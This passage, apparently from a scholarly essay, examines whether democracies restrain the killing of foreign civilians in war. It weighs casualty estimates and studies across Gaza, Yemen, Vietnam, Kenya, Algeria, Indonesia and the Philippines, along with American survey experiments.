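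Practice also changed as guided bombs, which American crews used in large numbers in the last years of the Vietnam War, made it possible to destroy a bridge without destroying the surrounding district. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 and killed about 500 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch, far fewer than died in one night of bombing in Tokyo in 1945. Bombing also harmed civilians indirectly. In 1991 American-led forces destroyed much of Iraq's electricity supply, which disabled water and sewage plants and spread disease.

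Strachan accepts Downes's finding that democracies were as likely as other states to target civilians until about 1970. Better weapons, stricter law and the public reaction to Vietnam are among the plausible reasons for the later improvement. But most wars that democracies have fought against other states since then were also short, and the democracies lost few soldiers in them. If governments attack civilians out of desperation, we can learn little from those wars about how democracies would behave in a long war that they feared losing.

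### Gaza since October 2023

Israel's war in Gaza tests whether the newer restraints hold in a long war that Israel's leaders described as a fight for survival. Israel is fighting Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, rather than another state, but it has used air power and a blockade, as in earlier wars between states. On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel, most of them civilians, and took about 250 hostages. Israel then bombed and invaded Gaza. Gaza's two million residents have no vote in Israel, although Israel controls most of their borders and decides what may enter. They have also been unable to vote Hamas out, because Palestinians have not elected a parliament since 2006.

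By 26 November 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded 74,772 deaths, including 1,705 since the ceasefire of October 2025, according to Anadolu's *19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Israeli attacks on Gaza despite ceasefire*. The ministry counts bodies that reach hospitals, people who die later of their wounds, remains that rescuers recover, and older cases whose files it has checked, so the daily increase is a poor guide to how many people were killed that day. Libnanews' *Gaza* (2026) reports that the total rose by 22 between 5 and 7 November, but only six of these were deaths in new attacks. Two were deaths from earlier wounds, two were recovered remains, and twelve were older cases.

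UN agencies and independent experts generally consider the Gaza health ministry's records reliable, according to Daily Sabah's *Israel kills 8 Gazans to push genocidal war's death toll past 73,000*. The records are probably incomplete because bodies remain under the rubble. Researchers led by Zeina Jamaluddine, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, compared the ministry's hospital lists with an online survey and obituaries on social media. From the overlap between the lists, they estimated that 64,260 people had died of injuries by the end of June 2024, when the ministry had counted 37,877. Neither figure includes most deaths from disease or hunger.

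The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters. In January 2025 the Israeli military claimed to have killed nearly 20,000 fighters in Gaza, when the ministry's total was about 47,000. If both figures are right, more than half of the dead were not fighters, though this does not show how many of the deaths were democide. Poor accuracy explains much less of the killing than it did in 1941, because Israeli aircraft can usually hit the building they aim at. The main questions are how officers chose targets, sometimes using software, and how much harm they allowed. Yeni Şafak's *Gaza authorities report 5,147 Israeli ceasefire violations* reports that the UN Satellite Centre found damage to 82 per cent of all structures in Gaza.

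Israel also restricted food. On 9 October 2023 the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, announced a complete siege, with no electricity, food or fuel. Israel later let in varying amounts of aid, but stopped all of it from early March to mid-May 2025, saying that Hamas was stealing supplies and that pressure would help free the hostages. In August 2025 the IPC, the system that UN agencies use to classify hunger, confirmed a famine in and around Gaza City. Israel rejected the finding. This case does not contradict Sen's claim about democracies and famine, because the hungry people could not vote in the state that controlled their food.

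In September 2025 three experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council and led by Navi Pillay, a former UN human rights chief, concluded that Israel had committed genocide. They found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the 1948 Genocide Convention: killing members of the group, causing them serious harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy them, and preventing births. According to The New Arab's *UN experts confirms what Palestinians have long said* (2025), their evidence included the scale of the killing, the obstruction of aid, forced displacement and the destruction of a fertility clinic.

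Intent is the hardest part to prove. The experts cited statements by Israeli leaders, including Gallant's remark that Israel was fighting "human animals" and President Isaac Herzog's that an "entire nation" was responsible for the attack. Israeli officials maintain that Gallant meant Hamas, and Herzog said soon afterwards that nothing could justify killing innocent people. The experts concluded that genocidal intent was "the only reasonable inference", according to BBC's *Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, UN commission of inquiry says*. Israel denies genocide and says its aim was always to destroy Hamas's military and governing capabilities. It also says that it acted in self-defence, that it warned civilians to leave areas it was about to attack, and that Hamas fights from among them.

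The statements are therefore less decisive than the pattern of conduct, especially the obstruction of food, which is hard to explain as an attack on fighters. Even if a court accepts Israel's account of its aims, recklessness by Israeli ministers or commanders could still make some of the deaths democide.

The experts' finding is not a court judgment. In December 2023, South Africa brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. The court has issued three binding orders requiring Israel, among other things, to prevent genocidal acts and allow aid into Gaza. The Citizen's *ICJ sets new deadlines for SA-Israel genocide in Gaza case* says the orders have done little to stop the attacks or get aid through. Israel filed its written defence in March 2026 and challenged the court's jurisdiction. South Africa has until November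 2027 to reply, and Israel has until May 2029 to respond. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ sets next phase of South Africa's Gaza genocide case* (2026), the court has set no date for hearings and has not yet considered whether the accusation is true.

On 21 November 2024 the ICC, which tries individuals, issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for Gallant, and for Mohammed Deif, the Hamas military commander. The charges against Netanyahu and Gallant include using starvation as a method of warfare. Netanyahu accused the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, of inventing the charges to distract from accusations of sexual misconduct. Khan denied the accusations, but the court's member states voted to remove him in 2026. His misconduct does not decide whether the charges are sound, since judges had to approve the warrants. By August 2026 his deputies had still not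 asked judges to confirm the charges, the next step towards a trial, a delay that *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticised.

*The court that forgot the law*, a JNS opinion article, makes three legal arguments against the ICC's warrants. First, Israel never joined the court, so the court's jurisdiction rests on Palestine's membership, and it is disputed whether Palestine is a state. Second, the Oslo Accords gave the Palestinian Authority no power to try Israelis, so it had no such power to pass on to the court. Third, the ICC may act only where national courts are unwilling or unable to, and Israel's Supreme Court regularly rules against its own government. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the question is whether Israel has genuinely investigated the decisions for which the ICC wants to try its leaders.

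Other democracies disagree about the warrants. Joe Biden called the one for Netanyahu outrageous, and under Donald Trump the United States sanctioned the court's judges and prosecutors. The European Parliament awarded the court its Sakharov Prize for human rights, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *European Parliament awards ICC top human rights prize* (2026). In November 2026 an American federal judge ruled that Trump had the authority to order sanctions against ICC judges and that the US Constitution protects people who want to submit evidence to the court.

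## Whether voters restrain the killing of foreign civilians

International courts can rarely try the leaders of a powerful democracy, so the safety of foreign civilians depends heavily on what that country's voters will tolerate. Political scientists have made opposite predictions about whether voters will restrain the killing.

The first prediction is that the democratic habits, elections and free press that protect citizens at home also protect foreign civilians, because voters will object when their army kills unarmed people. The second is that the more leaders fear voters, the more attractive they will find bombing or starving a city, because voters also hate losing their own soldiers. A general who expects to lose 10,000 men storming a city can save most of them by bombing or starving it first, and the soldiers' families can vote while the city's residents cannot.

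There is some evidence that domestic institutions affect how willing a state is to lose its soldiers. *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties* (Horowitz, Simpson and Stam, 2011) compared battle losses in wars between states and found that volunteer armies lost far fewer soldiers than conscript armies. Presumably a government that has to persuade people to enlist has more reason to keep them alive. The finding does not show that civilians died in the soldiers' place.

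### Long wars and wars for land

Downes tested his theory of desperation on wars between states from 1816 to 2003. For each state he recorded whether it had adopted civilian victimization, his term for attacking civilians deliberately or indiscriminately. This measure is yes or no, so a siege that killed 5,000 people counts the same as a bombing campaign that killed 300,000.

Civilian victimization became more likely in wars of attrition, long wars in which each side tries to wear the other down, and in wars to annex territory. An invader who means to keep the land sees its inhabitants as a threat to his army and a likely source of later rebellion, so he kills them or drives them out. The graziers of Queensland had a similar motive, but Downes studied only wars between states.

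The two motives should lead to killing at different stages of a war. A desperate government turns on civilians after its armies have stalled, whereas one that wants the land has a reason to attack them from the start. Downes's book *Targeting Civilians in War*, which grew out of this work, applies the theory to the Boer War, the blockade of Germany, the bombing of cities in the Second World War and the ethnic cleansing of the 1948 Palestine War. He concludes that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when desperate. He also thinks that targeting civilians is a calculated risk rather than an irrational choice, even though it often fails.

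Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, counted deaths rather than strategies in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. He found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 non-combatants. In wars of attrition, they killed about as many as autocracies, and perhaps more. He found little support for the idea that democratic norms protect enemy civilians.

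Downes only partly supports the second prediction. If leaders fear the voters, they should also choose easy, quick wars, which would keep civilian deaths low, but Downes did not find this. He also did not find that democracies killed fewer civilians in more recent wars. This seems to conflict with Strachan's view that their conduct improved after about 1970. Both could be right, because a government can stop aiming at civilians and still kill many of them in attacks on military targets.

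### How much rests on Britain and the United States

Few democracies have killed 50,000 civilians in a war against another state. The likely cases are the blockade of Germany, the bombing of Germany and Japan, and the American wars in Korea and Vietnam, so Britain and the United States were probably responsible for most of them.

Comparisons of such rare events can depend on a few cases, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 8 of 80 democratic participants in wars passed the threshold, and 12 of 240 others did. The rates are 10 and 5 per cent, so democracies look twice as dangerous. Suppose also that without the two world wars, the counts are 3 of 75 democratic participants and 6 of 220 others. The rates fall to 4 and 2.7 per cent, and moving one democratic case below the threshold would remove the difference.

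The result also depends on how a researcher divides the deaths from a joint campaign among allies. If the Allied blockade caused a quarter of the 424,000 German deaths in the 1928 estimate, it killed about 106,000 people, well over the threshold. Dividing those deaths equally among Britain, France and Italy gives about 35,000 each, below the threshold. Strachan points out that nobody knows the civilian losses of the First World War even to the nearest million, so better data will not settle such questions.

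A threshold also puts a state that killed 60,000 civilians in the same category as Nazi Germany, which killed millions. So Downes's result does not mean that democracies killed more people in total. The result may partly reflect wealth, because killing at a distance takes a navy or a bomber fleet. That would fit Rummel's finding about state strength and foreign democide.

Still, leaving out the world wars would be an unfair test of Downes's theory. Those were the wars democracies most feared losing, and the theory predicts restraint in most of the others. The result is best read as describing what a few powerful democracies did in a handful of long wars.

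### A study that found no difference

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) also studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003, and found no evidence that a state's type of government affected how many civilians it killed on purpose. It found no evidence either that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than states that had not, even when the state was a democracy or when both sides had joined.

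Valentino and colleagues think states kill enemy civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or reduce the enemy's war production. They found, as expected, that states killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas and wars for ambitious aims such as conquest. Downes largely agrees on these points.

Their results stayed the same when they dropped both world wars. They had split each war into several fronts, because different states did most of the fighting in different regions, and this gave the two wars extra weight.

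Valentino and colleagues say they cannot identify exactly why they and Downes disagree about democracy, but they describe three important differences in method. They counted deaths, while Downes's first study recorded only whether a state had victimized civilians. They measured what share of a war each side spent on a given strategy, while Downes put each war in one category or the other. The Boers, for example, fought conventionally for some months and then as guerrillas for about 70 per cent of the war. Finally, Valentino and colleagues included every state that fought, while Downes left out those he judged unable to kill enemy civilians. They object that such judgements are subjective, and that knowing who did kill civilians may influence a researcher. But if the states he left out were mostly weak dictatorships that killed nobody, leaving them out would have made democracies look better,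 so this choice probably does not explain why his result was less favourable to democracies.

An average effect of zero could mean that democracy makes no difference, or that voters restrain their leaders in easy wars and push them towards killing civilians in hard ones. Either way, neither Downes nor Valentino and colleagues found that civilians were generally safer when their country was fighting a democracy.

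### Allies and trading partners

A state's treaty promises may restrain other states more than itself. Appel and Prorok (2018), in *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, argue that a state at war kills fewer civilians if it expects punishment from the countries it depends on. They measured this expectation by the share of the state's trade that is with countries that have ratified treaties against targeting civilians, and by the share of its allies' military strength that belongs to such countries.

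In wars between states from 1900 to 2003, states with higher scores killed fewer civilians, whether or not they had ratified the treaties themselves. The effect remained when Appel and Prorok accounted for whether a state and most of its partners were both democratic, both European or shared a legal system. They checked this because governments that care about civilians may choose similar governments as friends, in which case the friends would not be restraining them. The evidence is weaker for allies than for trade, since the effect of allies passed only a loose test of statistical significance in several checks. Appel and Prorok, too, found no significant effect of the warring state's own type of government.

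An earlier article, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, concentrated on democracies as third parties. Democracies may therefore do more for foreign civilians as third parties to a war than when they are fighting in it. For example, the United States protested against Japan's bombing of Chinese cities in 1938 but firebombed Tokyo in 1945.

This is less reassuring for people whom the United States itself attacks, because its allies and trading partners usually need it more than it needs them. Appel and Prorok tested whether militarily stronger states were harder to restrain and found no clear sign that they were. But they measured each state's strength relative to its enemy's, which is little help in judging whether its allies and trading partners could punish it without doing too much harm to themselves.

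### What Americans say they would accept

Data on wars cannot show what voters would have accepted. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war that begins when Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 sailors, which Truthout compares to Pearl Harbor. The United States can either continue a ground invasion that might kill 20,000 of its soldiers, or attack Iranian civilians from the air to end the war. The possible air attacks are a conventional or nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million.

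Most respondents preferred each of the two attacks that would kill 100,000 people to the invasion, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. Fewer than half preferred the attack that would kill 2 million. But when asked whether they would support a president who had already chosen a strike, just over 59 per cent said yes for each of the nuclear attacks, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

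The first nuclear strike would kill 5 Iranian civilians for each American soldier it might save, and the other would kill 100. The twentyfold increase in deaths changed what people preferred but hardly changed how many would back the president. If people respond the same way in a real war, public opinion will restrain a president mainly before he decides, when he may be keeping his plans secret.

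In another version of the survey, the United States could end the war by negotiation if it let Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, remain as a spiritual leader. More than 40 per cent of respondents preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians. Concern for American soldiers does not explain this well, and War on the Rocks attributes it to a desire for vengeance. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for protecting civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

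Carpenter and Montgomery found more restraint in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They repeated one of the main questions with variations and concluded that most Americans would probably oppose such an attack in a real war. According to UMass Amherst, more than 80 per cent of their respondents said that civilians should never be the object of attack. That figure alone does not refute Sagan, because people can sincerely hold a principle and still abandon it to save 20,000 American lives. But the answers changed with the wording, which is a reason to distrust any single percentage.

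The survey may also have partly created the opinions it measured. *Breaking Bad?*, by Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, found that asking people for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of the law. A pollster who offers the killing of 100,000 civilians as one of two options implies that it is a legitimate option. This criticism of the surveys is good but not reassuring, because a president can offer the public the same choice. In a 2020 survey described in *Killing Machines* (2025), conservative Americans were more inclined than others to disregard the law of war, and video clips of Donald Trump could strengthen that tendency.

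People also judge soldiers by the cause they fight for. Sagan and Valentino later surveyed 750 Americans about soldiers' conduct in a war, and found that respondents gave much more leeway to soldiers on the side they considered just. Sagan told Stanford News, in *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers*, that he had expected Americans to excuse only their own army, but that they excuse anyone they think is fighting for a just cause. Most people think their own country's wars are just, at least at the start, so this leniency will usually benefit their own army.

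Real events suggest that voters are less indifferent when they can see the victims. In April 2004 the American broadcaster CBS showed photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and support for the war fell sharply. Roblin argues in a dissertation, described by Inkstick, that the cause was a basic revulsion at cruelty to people who cannot defend themselves rather than concern for the law. But that month was also the deadliest for American troops since the invasion, so American deaths may have turned some voters against the war. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) also conclude, in *A Matter of Principle*, that Americans weigh more than costs and the chance of success, and that their support for an intervention depends partly on whether the local population consents to it.

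Governments may also rarely face the survey's choice between invading a country and destroying a city. The United States and Israel did attack Iran on 28 February 2026, in what The Forge, an Australian military publication, describes as a campaign of targeted assassinations, drones and missile strikes. A government that can fight from a distance loses few soldiers, so it has less reason to burn cities to save its troops, but its voters also have less reason to pay attention.

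### Precision weapons and autocracies

Bales and Mutschler (2025), in *A New Autocratic Way of War?*, defend a version of the first prediction. They argue that precision weapons help a government hit the targets it chooses, and that its political system determines which targets it chooses. Democratic leaders face elections and a press that reports civilian deaths, so they tend to use accurate weapons to avoid killing civilians. Autocrats face little such pressure and can use the same weapons to destroy the things civilians need to live.

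Bales and Mutschler's main case in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* is the air war that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates fought in Yemen against the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of the west of the country. They cite more than 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022. More than a third hit civilian sites, including farms, markets, fishing boats and water plants, and the targets of another 39 per cent are unknown. If both figures are shares of all the raids, more than half of the raids with a known target hit a civilian site.

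Bales and Mutschler think the raids on civilian sites were meant to make Houthi areas unliveable, and point out that these raids occurred only there. The location is weak evidence, because a merely careless air force would also have bombed where its enemy was. The choice of targets is stronger evidence, since it is hard to hit so many farms and water plants by accident.

They compare this with Syria, where Saudi and Emirati aircraft joined the American-led coalition against the Islamic State, a jihadist group. There the United States supplied the intelligence, set the targeting rules and controlled operations, and the two air forces kept more closely to military targets. The comparison is useful because the pilots came from the same two autocracies, but the wars differed. The Houthis were on Saudi Arabia's border and the Islamic State was not, so the Saudis had less to gain from driving Syrian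 civilians out of their homes. Democratic involvement without control is also not enough to protect civilians, since the United States armed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen and for years refuelled its aircraft.

The main restraint on the bombing of Yemen came from abroad, which fits Appel and Prorok's findings. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, foreign governments and organisations paid more attention to Saudi conduct. Attacks on civilians declined for a time, then rose again when United Nations monitoring weakened.

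The United States later bombed the Houthis itself, after they attacked ships in the Red Sea. The Yemeni human rights organisation Mwatana found that these operations had caused hundreds of civilian casualties (*Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen*, 2026). The Americans struck many places that the Saudi-led coalition had bombed earlier, and survivors told Mwatana that the American strikes had killed and injured more civilians. Their accounts show that a democracy's use of precision weapons can seem no gentler to the people living under it. But they compare strikes at particular sites, and the Saudi-led campaign lasted seven years, so they do not show that the American campaign was worse overall or that it aimed at civilians. The Pentagon has reported killing 153 civilians in Yemen in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but has not publicly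 acknowledged any civilian deaths from the strikes of 2024.

Gaza is the hardest case for Bales and Mutschler, because Israel has elections, courts and open public debate. They acknowledge that the war has caused immense civilian harm. They mention Hamas's use of dense urban areas and the trauma of 7 October 2023. They also point out that V-Dem, a project that rates how democratic states are, has downgraded Israel from a liberal to an electoral democracy. On their account, weaker checks on Netanyahu's government may have made civilian deaths less of a political problem for it.

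V-Dem rates a state's political institutions rather than how it fights abroad, so this explanation avoids the circularity that weakened Rummel's argument about secret agencies. But it does not explain why Britain in 1943 and the United States in 1945 burned cities while their legislatures and courts were working. Israel announced its complete siege two days after the Hamas attack, which suggests fear and anger more than a gradual loss of checks. Israeli ministers also faced voters who wanted the hostages back and Hamas defeated, and the two opposite predictions differ over what a government will do to foreigners when its voters badly want such things.

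### Easy wars and hard ones

Civilians died in the American wars in Iraq in 1991 and 2003, but Downes argues that the United States did not aim to kill them, because quick victories over much weaker enemies let democracies win without giving up their principles. He is unsure whether that restraint would survive a war against a stronger opponent.

The evidence therefore suggests that many voters dislike the killing of foreign civilians and that this can restrain leaders when restraint requires little sacrifice. It does not support the claim that democracy reliably protects enemy civilians in a long war with heavy losses. In such a war, a democratic government may treat them as badly as a dictatorship would, and pressure from other states may protect them better than the government's own voters do.

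Nobody has yet tested this statistically on the newest wars. The data used by Downes, Valentino, and Appel and Prorok end in 2003, so they leave out Yemen, Ukraine and Gaza. The data also cannot test the claim by Bales and Mutschler that democracies and autocracies use precision weapons differently, because few armies had many such weapons before then.

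## Killing of civilians in wars against guerrillas

Guerrillas are usually harder to identify than the soldiers of an enemy state, because they avoid open battle and live among civilians, who feed them, hide them and warn them when troops approach. Mao Zedong, the Chinese communist leader, compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the water they swim in. An army that cannot catch the guerrillas may try to cut them off from this support by killing villagers, burning their food or forcing them into guarded settlements. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands, all democracies at home, used some or all of these methods against people who had little or no say in those countries' governments.

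### Why armies attack villages

A regular army has more men and better weapons than the guerrillas, so it seeks battle and they avoid it. Its soldiers go into villages where some of the people they meet may have laid a mine the night before, but they can't tell which, because nobody wears a uniform. Villagers rarely point out the fighters, because the fighters will still be there when the soldiers leave. Frightened or angry soldiers then shoot people on suspicion.

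Commanders may also attack civilians as a strategy, because guerrillas cannot fight for long without food, recruits and information. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and concluded that mass killing is often a calculated attempt to defeat a major guerrilla movement. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars, and among guerrilla wars it was much more likely where local people actively supported the guerrillas or where the guerrillas seriously threatened the government.

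*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas) reproduced the finding that mass killing is more common in guerrilla wars, though *Varieties of civil war and mass killing* (Krcmaric, 2018) questions it for civil wars. The finding about popular support is harder to interpret, because if an army's killings drive villagers to join the guerrillas, strong support may be partly a result of the killing rather than its cause.

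The threat does not explain everything either. Scarinzi (2018) compared theories of this kind with historians' findings on Britain's campaigns during decolonisation, and concluded that the findings challenge the theories. In Malaya, for instance, the British combined coercion and persuasion differently in each phase of a twelve-year war.

Elected governments have the same military reasons as dictators to attack a guerrilla movement's supporters, and villagers in a colony cannot vote those governments out.

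### The Philippines

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and went to war with the new Filipino government the next year. The Filipino army lost the early battles and turned to guerrilla warfare. According to Rummel, American soldiers widely used torture and often shot prisoners and surrendering guerrillas. On the island of Samar in 1901, General Jacob Smith told a subordinate to kill everyone aged ten or over who could bear arms. In Batangas province, the army ordered villagers into guarded zones and destroyed houses and food outside them. Pischeda (2010) lists the American campaign among those in which governments crushed rebellions by systematically targeting civilians.

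Americans had a chance to vote against the war in 1900, when the Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, opposed keeping the Philippines. He lost to President William McKinley. The two men also disagreed about the currency and the economy, so the result was not a clear measure of what voters thought of the war, but it did not suggest that a president would lose office for killing Filipinos.

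Rummel estimated 128,000 murders by multiplying a guess at the total number of Filipino deaths by a guess that a quarter of them were murders. His results imply that he put total deaths at about 250,000 to 974,000, with a central figure near 512,000. His minimum for the murders is a tenth of the lowest total, and his maximum is half of the highest. He took into account an American general's claim that the war had killed a sixth of the people of Luzon, the largest island, or about 600,000.

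The State Department's history of the war gives much lower figures. It says that about 20,000 Filipino fighters died, and that as many as 200,000 civilians died from violence, famine and disease. The combined total is below the lowest that Rummel's method implies. If 220,000 people died and American soldiers murdered a quarter of them, the number murdered would be 55,000, less than half his central estimate. Nobody has good evidence for that share.

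### Kenya

White settlers held much of Kenya's best farmland. In 1952 the British colonial government declared an emergency against the Mau Mau, a rebel movement that recruited mainly among the Kikuyu people. Mau Mau fighters killed 32 white settlers and about 2,000 African civilians. *Histories of the Hanged* (London Review of Books) reports that the British hanged more than 1,000 Kikuyu and detained at least 150,000. *Mass Killings of Civilians in Counter-Insurgency* (Plakoudas, 2015) reports that the British also forced about a million people into guarded villages, which cut the fighters off from their supporters. Much of the violence was between Kikuyu. *The Enemy Within* (Branch, 2007) points out that the loyalists who helped the government came from the same communities as the rebels.

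The official count of Mau Mau dead was about 12,000. The historian David Anderson thinks the real number was more than 20,000. The historian Caroline Elkins gave a far higher estimate, writing that between 130,000 and 300,000 Kikuyu were "unaccounted for" (quoted in African Review of Books' *Imperial Reckoning, The Untold Story of Britain's Gulag in Kenya*).

Elkins compared the censuses of 1948 and 1962. David Elstein set out the arithmetic behind her upper figure in a hostile letter to The New York Review of Books (2005). The Kikuyu, Embu and Meru, whom she treated as one population, grew by 42.4 per cent between the censuses, while three peoples further from the fighting grew by 61.4 per cent. The gap is about 19 percentage points, and 19 per cent of the 1.555 million Kikuyu, Embu and Meru counted in 1948 is nearly 300,000.

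Elstein objected that the Kikuyu alone, who were two-thirds of this population, grew by 56 per cent. The Meru grew by only 35 per cent and the Embu shrank by 15 per cent, although nobody has suggested that these two groups suffered most. A likelier reason is that census officials changed how they classified ethnic groups, which Elkins did not allow for. Applied only to the Kikuyu, her method gives a gap in growth of about 5 percentage points, or some 55,000 people. Even this number includes children who were never born because their fathers were in detention.

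The demographer John Blacker, who had planned and analysed the 1962 census, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 excess deaths in *The demography of Mau Mau* (2007) and thought 50,000 as good a guess as any. He used what women had told census takers about how many children they had borne and how many had died, then estimated deaths at other ages from the child deaths with a statistical model. He avoided comparing the Kikuyu with other peoples because the Kikuyu lived at higher altitudes with less malaria and normally had lower death rates. He admitted that the 1948 answers were incomplete and the margins of error large.

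Blacker's estimate is much more credible than Elkins's, but it is still four times the official count. About 26,000 of the 50,000 deaths he estimated were of children under ten, few of whom can have died in combat. The most likely causes are hunger and disease in the crowded villages. Whether these deaths were democide depends, as in Bengal, on what officials knew and could have done. Huth and Valentino apply the common threshold of 50,000 intentional deaths to mass killing in war, so a dataset using it would probably leave Kenya out. The error in Elkins's arithmetic does not cast doubt on the abuse in the camps. In 1959, guards at the Hola camp beat eleven detainees to death.

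### Algeria

Algeria was legally part of France. About a million Europeans lived there among some eight and a half million Muslims. Each community elected half of the Algerian assembly, and officials rigged the Muslims' elections. In November 1954 the National Liberation Front (FLN) began a war for independence, in which it killed Europeans and also Muslims who cooperated with the French.

The French army in Algeria held whole communities responsible for attacks nearby. In August 1955 FLN supporters massacred more than a hundred people around the town of Philippeville. French troops and settlers then killed 1,273 Muslims by the official count, or 12,000 by the FLN's. In Algiers in 1957, paratroopers routinely tortured suspects. Paul Teitgen, the official who supervised the police there, counted 3,024 people who had disappeared in custody. In the countryside the army declared forbidden zones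 where soldiers could shoot anyone they saw, and moved about two million villagers into camps. Michel Rocard, a civil servant, reported in 1959 that many children in the camps were dying of hunger and disease.

The Algerian government commemorates 1.5 million dead from the war of independence. The French army claimed to have killed about 141,000 FLN fighters. Historians who compared the censuses of 1954 and 1966 have estimated that 250,000 to 300,000 Muslims died.

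Algeria's censuses make a toll of 1.5 million very unlikely. They recorded about 8.4 million Muslims in 1954 and about 12 million people in 1966. If the war killed 1.5 million, the population would have reached about 13.5 million without it, which would have required growth of about 4 per cent a year for twelve years. Hardly any country has grown that fast without immigration. But the lower estimate may be too low, because the 1954 census missed many rural Muslims, and a larger population in 1954 would mean that more people were missing by 1966.

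These totals combine FLN fighters who died in battle, prisoners whom the French murdered, people who died in the camps, and Muslim civilians whom the FLN killed (about 16,000 by the French count), so they are not estimates of democide. Still, it is plausible that French forces murdered tens of thousands of people, given the disappearances in one city in one year and the reprisals in the countryside.

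### Indonesia

Japan, which had occupied the Dutch colony of Indonesia, announced its surrender in August 1945, and Indonesian nationalists declared independence two days later. Indonesian fighters killed thousands of Dutch, Eurasian and Chinese civilians in the following months. The Netherlands sent more than 100,000 soldiers, many of them conscripts, to recover the colony. They took most of the main towns in two offensives, in 1947 and 1948, but the new republic's forces fought on as guerrillas.

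Dutch soldiers tortured and executed prisoners, burned villages and shelled others. In South Sulawesi, from December 1946, commandos under Captain Raymond Westerling assembled villagers, picked out men they suspected and shot them without trial. Indonesians have traditionally put the number of dead there at 40,000, while historians working from Dutch records have found evidence for a few thousand.

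The usual estimate for the whole war is about 100,000 Indonesian dead. It comes from Dutch military reports of enemy losses, so it is little help in working out how many were civilians. A patrol that had shot a farmer had a strong incentive to report him as a guerrilla, and gunners could not count the people their shells killed several miles away. The reports also leave out people who died of hunger or disease.

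In 1969 the Dutch government reviewed its archives and acknowledged some "excesses", but concluded that the armed forces as a whole had behaved correctly. In February 2022 a research programme run by three Dutch institutes rejected that conclusion. It found that Dutch forces had used extreme violence frequently and structurally, and that political, military and legal authorities had tolerated it. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, apologised the same day.

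The 2022 conclusion weakens Rummel's picture of a few secretive agencies operating like dictatorships inside a democracy, because Dutch ministers and judges were among those who should have stopped the killing but let it continue. However, the public did not learn the full extent of the killing for more than seventy years, which fits Rummel's view that officials hide such violence.

### Firepower and body counts in Vietnam

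In South Vietnam, the United States was defending an allied government against the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas supported by North Vietnam. American troops arrived in large numbers in 1965, and more than half a million were there by 1969. They relied mainly on firepower. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, calculate that the United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every person in South Vietnam. Half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common American bomber, fell more than 447 feet from the target, so a crew aiming at guerrillas could easily hit a village next to them.

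The rules of engagement allowed much of this. If anyone fired from near a village, American forces could attack the village without warning. If they only suspected its people of helping the Viet Cong, they were supposed to warn the village first and, whenever possible, get approval from a South Vietnamese official. In practice, some officials gave blanket permission for their whole region, and the warning might be leaflets dropped over a wide area.

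In a free-fire zone, soldiers could shoot at anyone, on the theory that civilians had been warned to leave and those who stayed must be the enemy. In 1970, investigators in an internal American inquiry doubted that the warnings were effective or thorough. Many peasants could not afford to move, and some who fled to the cities came back because they could not make a living there. American leaflets told unarmed people to expel armed men. One warned, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this", with a picture of a bombed village.

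Kocher and colleagues note that there is no direct evidence of a policy to terrorise civilians throughout South Vietnam, though some units may have done so unofficially. Even without such a policy, the killing could count as democide through recklessness if commanders knew that people had stayed behind.

Guerrilla war has no front line whose movement shows who is winning. American commanders in Vietnam therefore relied on other measures, above all the number of enemy dead. They hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which the Viet Cong lost more people than they could recruit. But dead farmers were hard to tell from dead guerrillas, and a unit looked more successful if it counted both as guerrillas. In 1970 the army's general counsel examined the charge that the body count encouraged soldiers to break the rules of engagement and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it. In a later survey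 of generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam, only 19 per cent said that the chain of command had carefully followed the rules before the My Lai massacre became public in late 1969.

The body count reported for Operation Speedy Express appears to have included thousands of civilians. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the US Army's 9th Infantry Division, under General Julian Ewell, fought in the densely populated farmland of the Mekong Delta. It reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters but captured fewer than 750 weapons, about one for every fifteen reported dead. Fewer than 300 of its own soldiers died. In 1972 Kevin Buckley of *Newsweek* reported that as many as 5,000 of the dead might have been civilians. The army's Inspector General estimated between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian deaths in an investigation that the army kept confidential.

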